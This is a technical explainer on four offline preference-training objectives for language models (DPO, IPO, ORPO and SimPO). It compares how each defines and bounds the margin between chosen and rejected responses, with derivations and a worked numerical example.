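# DPO, IPO, ORPO and SimPO: how four offline preference objectives treat the margin between chosen and rejected responses

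## Preference pairs and four ways to measure the margin

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), identity preference optimisation (IPO), odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) and simple preference optimisation (SimPO) are objectives for training language models on comparisons between answers. Each training example is a prompt with two answers, one of which a judge has marked as better. All four objectives train the model to favour the better answer. Developers typically apply them late in training, to make a model's answers more helpful or less harmful.

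Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced DPO, the first of the four methods, as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF fits a separate reward model to human judgements and then trains the language model to score highly under it. DPO replaces both steps with one supervised loss. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, argued that DPO overfits when the judgements are nearly unanimous, and proposed IPO to fix this. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, and Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, removed the frozen copy of the model that DPO and IPO need for comparison. The family is still in use. Lambert, in *Lecture 6* of his course on post-training, lists Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, both from 2025, among the models with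 a DPO stage, though he thinks DPO can produce a good model but not the best one.

For each preference pair, every objective computes a margin and converts it into a loss. The margin measures how strongly the model favours the chosen response over the rejected one. The four objectives compute it differently, and on some pairs their margins have opposite signs.

### Log-probabilities, pairs and the reference model

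A language model writes a response one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the prompt and the text so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of these step-by-step probabilities. Such products become tiny very quickly, so everyone works with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

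$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $|y|$ its length in tokens, and $\pi$ the model, seen as a probability distribution over responses. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Every term in the sum is zero or negative, so adding tokens to a response never raises its log-probability. A long response therefore usually has a lower log-probability than a short one, regardless of quality.

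A preference pair is a prompt with a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "winning" and "losing"). Hugging Face's software guide *DPO Trainer* gives the example of the prompt "The sky is", with "blue" chosen and "green" rejected. A person may judge the responses, but Lambert notes that in most modern DPO work a strong model supplies the labels. The label records which response won, but not by how much.

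Training is offline when the set of pairs stays fixed throughout. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, use the word to stress that the data are not collected interactively with the model being trained. The responses may still come from an earlier state of the same model. In one set-up, Meng and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt from the starting model, kept the best and the worst according to a scoring model, and trained on those fixed pairs.

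Preference training usually follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce good responses. The SFT loss is the negative log-probability of those responses, so minimising it makes their tokens more likely. It has no term that makes bad responses less likely, and preference pairs fill that gap. In DPO and IPO, the SFT model is the starting point for the policy, and a frozen copy of it serves as the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, against which the loss measures how far the policy has moved.

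All the calculations below use the same invented preference pair. The rejected response is twice as long as the chosen one, and the policy has already moved slightly from its reference model.

| | Tokens | Policy log-probability | Reference log-probability | Policy average per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 20 | −20 | −22 | −1.0 |
| Rejected | 40 | −36 | −34 | −0.9 |

### Rewards, preferences and distance from the reference

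The step from "this response won" to a loss function needs a model of how judges choose. Nearly all of this literature starts from the one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives every response a single score, the reward $r(x, y)$, and makes the probability of a preference depend on the difference between two rewards:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

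The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a preference probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 4 gives 98%. No finite difference gives 100%. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change the probability, which depends only on their difference. The model also places all responses on a single scale, so it can't represent cycles where judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

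RLHF fits a reward model by maximising the probability that the Bradley-Terry model assigns to the recorded choices. This is equivalent to minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))$ over the pairs.

The fitted reward is trustworthy only for responses resembling the ones it came from, so RLHF also penalises the policy for drifting away from the reference. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

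$$\text{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence measures how much more log-probability the policy gives a response than the reference does, averaged over responses drawn from the policy. It is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. If only two responses are possible and the reference gives each of them 50%, a policy that splits 80 to 20 has a divergence of about 0.19, and one that splits 99 to 1 has a divergence of about 0.64. This average is awkward to use in offline training, which never draws responses from the policy.

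RLHF then maximises expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, with $\beta$ setting the price of drift. The policy that solves this problem has a known form: it multiplies the reference probability of each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. The rescaling factor is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels when two responses are compared, and what remains is

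$$r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l) = \beta \left( \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right)$$

The right-hand side contains no reward model, only log-probabilities that anyone with the policy and the reference can compute.

### A common template

Tang and colleagues build a general family of losses on this identity. They treat preference learning as a classification problem, in which the task is to predict which of two responses the judge picked. The most natural loss would count mistakes, charging 1 for a pair in the wrong order and 0 for a pair in the right order. But that loss is flat on either side of zero, so gradient descent gets no direction from it. Statisticians have long replaced it with a smoother convex curve that slopes downwards through zero. Writing $h$ for the bracket in the equation above, the family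 is

$$\text{loss} = \mathbb{E}\left[f(\beta h)\right]$$

averaged over the pairs in the dataset. The logistic curve $f(z) = -\log \sigma(z)$ gives DPO. The squared curve $f(z) = (z - 1)^2$ gives IPO. A hinge, $f(z) = \max(0, 1 - z)$, gives the core of an earlier method named SLiC. The condition that Tang and colleagues place on $f$, besides convexity, is a negative slope at zero, so that a policy starting out identical to its reference gets a push in the right direction.

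Near that starting point the curves behave much alike. Expanding $f$ around $h = 0$ gives

$$f(\beta h) \approx f(0) + f'(0)\,\beta h + \tfrac{1}{2} f''(0)\,\beta^2 h^2$$

The linear term has a negative coefficient, so a larger margin lowers the loss. The quadratic term penalizes departures from the reference in either direction. It acts as a proxy for the KL penalty, but covers only the responses in the dataset. The curves differ at larger margins, where the logistic curve keeps falling more and more slowly, while the squared curve reaches a minimum and then rises.

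The balance between the two terms depends on $f''(0)/f'(0)$, whose absolute value is 1/2 for the logistic curve and 1 for this squared curve. So DPO needs roughly twice the $\beta$ of IPO, in this notation, to stay equally close to the reference early in training. Tang and colleagues found a difference in the same direction in a summarisation experiment judged by a large preference model. The squared loss performed best at a $\beta$ of about 1, and most of the other losses, including the logistic one, performed best nearer 10.

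As it stands, the template covers DPO and IPO. It also covers SimPO if the margin inside $f$ is allowed to differ from $h$. ORPO needs a different margin too, and it adds an SFT term, which Tang and colleagues leave outside their framework. With those allowances, "loss = f(margin)" describes the preference part of all four objectives, each of which combines a margin with a curve. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, also conclude that the methods they unify differ mainly in how they handle the margin. However, they mistakenly credit the template to Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues under the name ΨPO. In the IPO paper, Ψ acts on the probability that a judge prefers one response to another, whereas $f$ acts on the margin.

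### Four margins on one pair

The raw margin is the plain difference in log-probability:

$$m_{\text{raw}} = \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi(y_l \mid x)$$

For the example pair, the raw margin is −20 − (−36) = +16, so the policy is $e^{16}$, or about nine million, times more likely to produce the chosen response than the rejected one. Some of this gap is due to length, because the rejected response has 20 more tokens and each one lowers its log-probability. None of the four objectives uses the raw margin by itself, although a related method, CPO, does.

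The reference-relative margin subtracts the raw margin that the reference model has on the same pair:

$$h = m_{\text{raw}}(\pi) - m_{\text{raw}}(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

This is the same $h$ as in the template, with the terms in a different order. The reference has a raw margin of −22 − (−34) = +12, so $h$ = 16 − 12 = +4. Compared with the reference, the policy makes the chosen response $e^2$ (about 7.4) times more likely and the rejected one less likely by the same factor. DPO and IPO both use this margin.

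For any given pair, the reference's contribution is a constant, here 12. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) therefore treats DPO and IPO as functions of the policy's raw margin alone, with the reference as a fixed shift. If the reference's raw margin had been −12, the same improvement of 4 would leave the policy at −8, and the reference-relative margin would be positive even though the policy still gave the rejected response the higher probability. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) concludes that, under IPO, a policy that fits the loss perfectly ranks every pair correctly only if the target is large enough to overcome the reference's worst mistakes.

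The length-normalised margin compares averages per token:

$$m_{\text{len}} = \frac{\log \pi(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\log \pi(y_l \mid x)}{|y_l|}$$

This gives −1.0 − (−0.9) = −0.1. Token for token, the policy finds the rejected response slightly easier to write. SimPO uses this margin.

The log-odds margin starts from the same averages. Exponentiating the average log-probability gives $p$, the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and the odds are $p/(1-p)$:

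$$m_{\text{odds}} = \log \frac{p_w}{1 - p_w} - \log \frac{p_l}{1 - p_l}, \qquad p = \exp\left(\frac{\log \pi(y \mid x)}{|y|}\right)$$

ORPO uses the difference in log-odds as its margin. The chosen response has $p_w = e^{-1.0} \approx 0.368$ and log-odds of −0.541. The rejected response has $p_l = e^{-0.9} \approx 0.407$ and log-odds of −0.378. The margin is therefore about −0.16.

The raw and reference-relative margins rank the pair correctly, but the length-normalised and log-odds margins rank it incorrectly. DPO would therefore treat the policy as already having the right order, while SimPO would treat it as still having the wrong one. The length-normalised and log-odds margins always have the same sign, because the log-odds rise whenever the average log-probability rises, but they differ in scale. A small change in average log-probability changes the log-odds by $1/(1-p)$ times as much,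 which is about 1.6 times for this pair and would be 10 times at $p$ = 0.9.

These disagreements are common in practice. When Meng and colleagues checked a model after DPO training, only about half of the training pairs had a higher average log-probability for the chosen response. They count this against DPO because average log-probability is roughly what guides generation. That argument fits beam search, which keeps several candidate texts and often ranks them by that average, better than it fits plain sampling. A model that samples token by token produces each response with its full probability, $e^{-20}$ against $e^{-36}$ here, so the raw margin directly compares how likely the model is to produce each response.

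Subtracting a reference and dividing by length are also separate choices, and a developer can do both. Per token, the policy has gained an average of 0.10 over the reference on the chosen response and lost an average of 0.05 on the rejected one, so the margin with both corrections is +0.15. Lambert reports that Liquid AI trained its LFM2 model with a length-normalised form of DPO.

### The objectives side by side, and the trouble with beta

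In the table, $m$ stands for the margin named in the second column.

| Objective | Margin | Shape of f | Reference model | Hyperparameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Reference-relative | Logistic: $-\log \sigma(\beta m)$ | Yes | $\beta$ |
| IPO | Reference-relative | Squared: $(m - \frac{1}{2\tau})^2$ | Yes | $\tau$ |
| ORPO | Log-odds | Logistic: $-\log \sigma(m)$, weighted by $\lambda$ and added to the SFT loss | No | $\lambda$ |
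| SimPO | Length-normalised | Logistic with an offset: $-\log \sigma(\beta m - \gamma)$ | No | $\beta$, $\gamma$ |

Papers and code describe beta differently, so it helps to check what it means each time. In DPO, beta is the weight on the KL divergence penalty in the RLHF problem, and a larger value keeps the policy closer to the reference. Hugging Face's guide describes the same parameter as controlling "the strength of the preference signal", which a newcomer could easily take to mean that a larger value lets the policy move further from the reference. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues write the parameter as $\tau$, even when stating the DPO loss.

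IPO has the most variants. The original loss reaches its minimum at $h = 1/(2\tau)$, and Lambert writes the same target as $1/(2\beta)$. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) moves beta inside the square, as $(\beta h - \frac{1}{2})^2$, which keeps the minimum in the same place but multiplies the loss by $\beta^2$. Tang and colleagues use $(\beta h - 1)^2$, which puts the minimum at $1/\beta$, twice as far out. With $\tau$ or $\beta$ set to 0.1, the example pair's margin of 4 is 1 short of the target in the original loss and 6 short in Tang and colleagues' version.

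SimPO's beta multiplies an average per token and has no connection to KL divergence. Because of the averaging, it has to be much larger to have a comparable effect, and Meng and colleagues recommend 2.0 to 2.5. On the example pair, a SimPO beta of 2 is equivalent to multiplying the summed log-probability by 0.1 for the 20-token response and by 0.05 for the 40-token one. The ORPO paper has no beta, but Hugging Face's *ORPO Trainer* uses the name beta for the paper's $\lambda$ and sets it to 0.1 by default.

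Sources sometimes define the margin differently under the same name. Lambert's slide on ORPO defines the odds using the probability of the whole response, without averaging per token. Whole-response probabilities are so small that $1 - p$ is practically 1, and the log-odds margin on the example pair would be +16 instead of −0.16. For IPO, Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes a loss that averages log-probabilities over the response, whereas its DPO loss sums them. Averaging changes the example's margin from 4 to 0.15, so a target of 5 is slightly above the summed margin but more than thirty times the averaged one.

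## DPO: a logistic loss with no finite target

DPO's loss follows from the RLHF objective by exact algebra, but the derivation assumes that some finite reward best fits the judges' choices. Many preference datasets break that assumption, and researchers disagree about how much this matters when training runs for a limited time on a real model.

### From the RLHF objective to the loss

In symbols, the RLHF objective is

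$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The KL divergence is itself an average over the policy's responses, so both terms fit under one average. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation:

$$\min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta} r(x, y)\right]$$

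Because $r/\beta$ equals $\log \exp(r/\beta)$, the reward can move inside the logarithm, where it multiplies the reference probability. The product $\pi_{\text{ref}} \exp(r/\beta)$ is not yet a probability distribution, since it doesn't sum to one over all responses. Dividing it by its own sum, the partition function $Z(x)$, fixes that:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x, y)/\beta}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} e^{r(x, y')/\beta}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)$$

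The quantity to minimise is now $\text{KL}(\pi, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions match, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. Suppose there are two possible responses, the reference gives each 50%, and their rewards are 1 and 0. The optimal policy gives the better response 52.5% with $\beta$ = 10, 73% with $\beta$ = 1, and 99.995% with $\beta$ = 0.1.

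Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ directly for a language model, because $Z(x)$ sums over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{94}$ responses of 20 tokens alone. Rafailov and colleagues avoided the sum by solving for the reward instead of the policy. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

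The last term cancels in the difference between two rewards, so the Bradley-Terry probability that the chosen response wins is $\sigma(\beta h)$, where $h$ is the reference-relative margin of the optimal policy. The final step puts the policy in training in place of the unknown optimal one and fits it by maximum likelihood, just as one would fit a reward model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma(\beta h)\right]$$

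In Lambert's lecture the loss takes four lines of code, given the four log-probabilities for each pair.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that writing rewards as log-ratios loses no generality. Two reward functions that differ only by a term that depends only on the prompt predict the same preferences and have the same optimal policy. Each group of such functions contains exactly one of the form $\beta \log (\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, as long as the reference gives every response some probability. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that DPO and RLHF share an optimum even when the preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model. Their proof assumes that the reward-fitting loss has a minimum, which excludes rewards that diverge to infinity.

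### The gradient and its weight

The derivative of $-\log \sigma(u)$ is $-\sigma(-u)$. With $u = \beta h$, and with the reference's log-probabilities dropping out because they are constants, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-\beta h)\,\big(\nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

A training step moves against this gradient, so the bracketed term raises the chosen response's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's. The factor $\sigma(-\beta h)$, the gradient weight, is the probability that the rejected response wins under the rewards the current policy implies.

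| $\beta h$ | Implied probability that the chosen response wins | Gradient weight | Loss | $h$ if $\beta$ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.12 | 0.127 | 20 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 | 0.018 | 40 |
| 6 | 99.75% | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 60 |

The policy starts identical to its reference, so every pair starts in the top row, including pairs that the reference ranks wrongly. The running example has $h$ = 4. With $\beta$ = 0.1, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, $\beta h$ is 0.4, the loss is 0.513 and the weight is 0.40, which is still four-fifths of its starting value.

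The weight shrinks but never reaches zero or changes sign, so a larger margin always lowers the loss. Making the chosen response more likely can increase the margin only so far, because its log-probability can't rise above 0. If it reached 0 while the rejected response stayed at −36, $h$ would be 24. After that, $h$ could grow only if the rejected response became less likely.

Rafailov and colleagues report that a naive version without the weight can make the language model degenerate. Their unlikelihood baseline raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with no weight that depends on the margin. On prompts asking for summaries of Reddit posts, the samples they print consist mostly of the word "when" repeated. They attribute this failure to unconstrained minimisation of likelihood. They kept the baseline in a simpler experiment on film-review sentiment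 but left it out of the summarisation and dialogue comparisons because its output was generally meaningless.

This shows that some brake is necessary, but it is little evidence on whether the brake has to be DPO's. The reference model enters DPO's gradient only through the weight, so the baseline lost the reference model along with the weight. The baseline's loss also has no lower bound, since reducing the rejected response's log-probability by 1 lowers the loss as much at −1,000 as at −36. Other weights that fade at large margins might have prevented the collapse too. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) rescales the DPO loss so that it keeps a usable limit as $\beta$ goes to zero, and in that limit the weight is constant. Kruzhilov considers the limit useful but less regularised, so a constant weight may be tolerable in some training runs.

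### What beta does during training

In the derivation, $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes drifting from the reference model. In the gradient, it multiplies every update and also appears inside the weight, where it determines how large the margin must be before the weight approaches zero.

A smaller $\beta$ can keep the policy closer to its reference, contrary to the usual advice, because $\beta$ also scales the gradient. At the start of training, the gradient with respect to the margin has magnitude $\beta/2$. Kruzhilov trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the preference dataset HelpSteer3 with plain stochastic gradient descent, and the first gradients were proportional to $\beta$ to within about 2% over a twentyfold range. With a very small $\beta$, the policy barely left its reference. As $\beta$ increased, the final KL divergence rose and then fell, measuring 0.83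 per token at $\beta$ = 0.002 and 0.54 at $\beta$ = 0.01.

Kruzhilov explains the curve with a simple stopping rule. Suppose that updates stop mattering once the gradient with respect to the margin falls below some tolerance $c$, which stands in for noise, a decaying learning rate and the limited length of the run. Setting $\beta \sigma(-\beta h) = c$ gives the margin at which training effectively stops:

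$$h_{\text{stop}} = \frac{1}{\beta} \log\left(\frac{\beta}{c} - 1\right), \qquad \beta > 2c$$

If $\beta$ is below $2c$, training never starts. The stopping margin peaks when $\beta$ is about $4.6c$ and then falls. The fitted tolerance $c$ was about 0.0006, which puts the peak near $\beta$ = 0.003. The usual $\beta$ of 0.1 is well above the peak, in the range where a larger $\beta$ does keep the policy closer to its reference. The peak's position depends on the optimiser and the learning rate. Adaptive optimisers such as AdamW rescale their steps, which hides much of the effect, although Kruzhilov found the same failure to learn with AdamW when $\beta$ was very small.

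Comparing DPO runs by their loss can be misleading because the loss depends only on the product $\beta h$. A margin of 4 with $\beta$ = 0.1 and a margin of 40 with $\beta$ = 0.01 both give a loss of 0.513. Kruzhilov shows runs with nearly identical loss curves whose KL divergences differ several-fold.

Lambert describes DPO's final KL distance as static because the method optimizes directly toward the optimum implied by the dataset and $\beta$, whereas online reinforcement learning keeps sampling new responses and applying a penalty to each. This description assumes that the implied optimum is at a finite distance.

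### When one response always wins

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that often no such optimum exists. Their argument runs as follows.

1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the preference probability fixes the gap between the two rewards. If judges prefer one response 80% of the time, the gap is log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. If they always prefer it, no finite gap fits, and the best-fitting gap is infinite.
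2. The optimal policy has $h$ equal to that gap divided by $\beta$. A gap of 1.39 gives a margin of 13.9 when $\beta$ is 0.1 and of 1.39 when $\beta$ is 1, so $\beta$ controls the distance. An infinite gap divided by any $\beta$ is still infinite. The optimal policy then gives the losing response a probability of zero, however high the price of drift.
3. With only a few votes on a pair, a true preference of 80% can easily look like 100%. A single vote is always unanimous. Three votes on such a pair all agree 52% of the time.
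4. DPO fits the recorded votes. Its optimum therefore has an infinite margin even on pairs where people are really divided, and the KL penalty does nothing to prevent it.

Because the target gap is in log-odds, moving from a 50% preference to 60% adds 0.41 to it, while moving from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3. The target therefore changes most near certainty, where a handful of votes is too few to tell 99% from 99.9%.

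The conclusion also assumes that the policy can fit each pair separately. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) prove it under this assumption in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*. If no response appears in more than one pair and every response has its own parameter, then $h$ goes to infinity on every pair at every global minimum of the DPO loss, for any positive $\beta$. They say $\beta$ can slow this divergence but can't prevent it. They think the assumption is more realistic than it looks, since datasets hold one or a few votes per pair and models have billions of parameters. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also saw DPO ignore the reference in toy problems with three possible responses.

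An infinite margin is less of a concern for a language model than for a toy problem, though. With two equally likely responses, giving one a probability of zero produces a KL divergence of 0.69, the maximum in that setting. In the running example, the reference gives the rejected response a probability of $e^{-34}$, or about 2 in $10^{15}$. A policy could rule out that response and leave everything else almost unchanged, which would give it an infinite margin and a KL divergence of almost zero. So $\beta$ fails to limit the margin, but how far the policy drifts depends on what else changes when training lowers the probability of the rejected response.

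### How far the margin gets in practice

One reply is that the gradient weight fades long before the margin becomes extreme. Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, worked this out for a single pair under idealised, continuous gradient descent. The margin grows at the rate $\beta \sigma(-\beta h)$, and the solution is

$$e^{\beta h} + \beta h = \beta^2 t + \text{constant}$$

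where $t$ is training time. For large $t$, $h$ is roughly $\frac{1}{\beta} \log(\beta^2 t)$. The margin has no ceiling, but growth soon becomes very slow. Starting from zero, reaching $\beta h$ = 4 takes about seven times as long as reaching 2, and reaching 6 takes about seven times as long again. An isolated pair would stall at a moderate margin in any realistic run.

Xu and colleagues measured far larger margins than this. When they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics problems with $\beta$ = 0.1, the margin reached 1,540 after 2,000 steps. It reached between 160 and 465 in further runs on mathematics and programming data, and between 204 and 629 on six other models. A pair with a margin of 1,540 has a gradient weight of about $10^{-67}$, so its own gradient must have become negligible long before the margin grew that large. Xu and colleagues fit the run with a logarithmic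 curve, which accounts for 85% of the variance, and use a fitted constant to absorb the difference between the single-pair theory and real training. The single-pair equation may give roughly the right shape for the curve, but it can't account for the size of the margins.

The optimiser is probably part of the explanation. Adam and AdamW divide each step by the recent size of the gradient, so when gradients shrink everywhere at once, the steps shrink much less. Xu and colleagues argue that this rescaling changes the speed of growth but not its direction, so it can't stop the growth either. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle both images and text, raises a different objection. When rejected responses are only moderately easy to tell apart from the chosen ones, the weight is small but not negligible, and the gradient it multiplies can be large and noisy,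 so the product can still destabilise training.

Another reply is that training stops early. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues accept that this helps, and every run does end with a finite margin. But then the learning rate, the number of steps and $\beta$ together determine how far the policy moves, instead of the optimum from the derivation. The developer also has to know when to stop. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, warn against relying on the validation loss, because it tracks the quality of the model's own responses only loosely. A single stopping time also has to suit both pairs whose margins are already too large and pairs still in the wrong order.

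The reply I would expect to matter most for noisy data is that pairs share parameters.

 

If the model can't tell a group of pairs apart, it has to give them all the same margin. When 80% of the votes in the group go one way, the best shared margin is finite, at 13.9 for $\beta$ = 0.1, the same as if the dataset had recorded the true preference. More generally, Xu and colleagues derive a margin of $\frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{1 - \varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$ when a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the votes is reversed. A shared margin can therefore reflect disagreement that isn't visible in single votes. This works only while the model hasn't memorised the exceptions, and a model with billions of parameters often can. Votes on mathematics problems probably conflict less than votes on open-ended answers, so the very large margins above may come from the setting where sharing limits the margin least.

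Shared parameters can also drive margins up. For $N$ pairs trained together, Xu and colleagues write the growth of pair $j$'s margin as

$$\frac{dh_j}{dt} = \frac{\beta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sigma(-\beta h_i)\; v_j \cdot v_i$$

where $v_i$ is the gradient of pair $i$'s margin with respect to the model's parameters. The term with $i = j$ is the pair's own push, which fades as its margin grows. The other terms fade only as the other pairs' margins grow. As long as some pairs remain hard, they keep moving pair $j$, upwards if the two gradients point in similar directions and downwards if they oppose each other. This is a plausible route to margins in the hundreds on pairs that the model learned early. The same coupling carries the push from the recorded rejected response to similar responses outside the dataset, and there it can cause real drift from the reference.

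These replies explain why DPO doesn't produce the zero probabilities that the theory predicts. But on unanimous data, $\beta$ still doesn't control the distance from the reference as it does in the derivation, because that distance depends on the details of the training run.

### Why a separate reward model helps

RLHF fits its reward model to the same votes with the same logistic loss, so its best-fitting rewards are infinite too. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues observe that in practice the reward model is underfitted, partly because developers regularise it, so its rewards stay finite. The KL penalty can then keep the optimal margin finite, at the reward gap divided by $\beta$. If the gap on a pair is 3, the optimal margin is 30 when $\beta$ is 0.1 and 3 when $\beta$ is 1.

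DPO has no separate stage where a reward model could underfit the rewards. The same network is both the reward model and the policy, so underfitting the rewards means undertraining the policy.

Underfitting offers only partial protection, because it keeps the reward gaps small without identifying which of them are errors. Barla and colleagues point out that RLHF and DPO both maximise an estimated reward as if it were exact. In their example, two responses have almost equal estimated rewards, but the slightly higher estimate is much less certain. Both methods favour the response with the higher estimate, even though the other would be the more cautious choice.

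Fisch and colleagues keep training offline but first train an explicit reward model. They then train the policy with a squared loss so that $\beta h$ matches the model's reward gap on each pair, which gives every pair its own finite target. They also tested a pessimistic version, which guards against errors by optimising for the worst case over several plausible reward models. These methods performed about as well as earlier direct methods on unbiased preference data, and significantly better than DPO and IPO when the data were biased.

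### Other logistic losses

Much of the argument still holds if another margin $m$ replaces $h$, with or without an offset $\gamma$. The loss $-\log \sigma(\beta m - \gamma)$ has the weight $\sigma(\gamma - \beta m)$. The offset changes a pair's initial weight, but the weight stays positive at every finite margin. If the policy can raise $m$ freely on every pair, the loss has no minimum at any finite margin, and it still fits a single vote as if it were unanimous. Xu and colleagues make this point about SimPO and about the preference loss of Meta's Llama 2, which used a different offset for each pair. ORPO's preference term has the same property, although the SFT term added to it also affects where the total loss has its minimum.

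The same is true of other curves besides the logistic. Kruzhilov considers losses of the form $-\log F(\beta h)$, where $F$ is the cumulative distribution of noise that can take any value, such as the normal distribution. All of them have the same factor of $\beta$ in front of the gradient. Since such an $F$ never reaches 1 at a finite margin, none of them has a finite target on a unanimous pair.

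The argument about regularisation doesn't apply to SimPO or ORPO. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues object that when votes are unanimous, the KL penalty fails to keep the policy near its reference. SimPO and ORPO have no such penalty because their losses don't include a reference model.

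## IPO: a squared loss that pulls towards a fixed margin

DPO has no finite target margin when the preference for one response is unanimous, because the log-odds of a probability of 1 are infinite. IPO keeps the reference-relative margin $h$ but uses preference probabilities directly instead of their log-odds. A probability can't exceed 1, so the best margin is finite, and the loss rises when the policy's margin exceeds it.

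### One objective behind RLHF, DPO and IPO

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues start from an objective that contains preference probabilities instead of rewards:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \mu}\left[\Psi\big(p(y \succ y' \mid x)\big)\right] - \tau\, \text{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The policy produces a response $y$, which is compared with a response $y'$ drawn from $\mu$, the distribution that generated the responses in the dataset. The probability $p(y \succ y' \mid x)$ is the share of judges who would prefer $y$ to $y'$. $\Psi$ can be any non-decreasing function, and $\tau$ sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the reference policy, like $\beta$ in DPO. This objective is called ΨPO.

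Its solution has the same form as the RLHF solution, with the average of $\Psi$ over opponents in place of the reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{g(y)/\tau}, \qquad g(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \mu}\left[\Psi\big(p(y \succ y' \mid x)\big)\right]$$

Suppose $\Psi$ is the logit, $\Psi(q) = \log \frac{q}{1-q}$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, $p$ equals $\sigma(r(x, y) - r(x, y'))$, and the logit inverts $\sigma$, leaving the reward difference. Averaging over $y'$ gives $r(x, y)$ minus a term that doesn't depend on $y$, which disappears when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. This choice of $\Psi$ therefore gives the same optimal policy as RLHF and DPO, as long as the Bradley-Terry model holds.

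IPO uses the identity, $\Psi(q) = q$, so $g(y)$ is the response's average win rate against the dataset's responses. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes the result as the RLHF loss with a different reward. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so no two responses can differ by more than 1 in reward or by more than $1/\tau$ in margin, even if every judge agrees. Going from a 99% preference to 99.9% adds 0.009 to the reward with the identity, compared with 2.3 with the logit.

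Any bounded $\Psi$ would keep the margin finite. The advantage of the identity is that a single vote, recorded as 1 or 0, is an unbiased estimate of $\Psi(p) = p$, which the next step requires. A single vote is not an unbiased estimate of $\Psi(p)$ when $\Psi$ is curved.

*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* calls IPO "preference model free" because its derivation does not require Bradley-Terry rewards. The tradeoff is that a response's score depends on the responses it is compared with, so a mediocre response scores well if the dataset consists mostly of bad ones. The survey also notes that an online version of IPO is equivalent to Nash-MD, a method that treats preference learning as a game between policies.

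### From win rates to single votes

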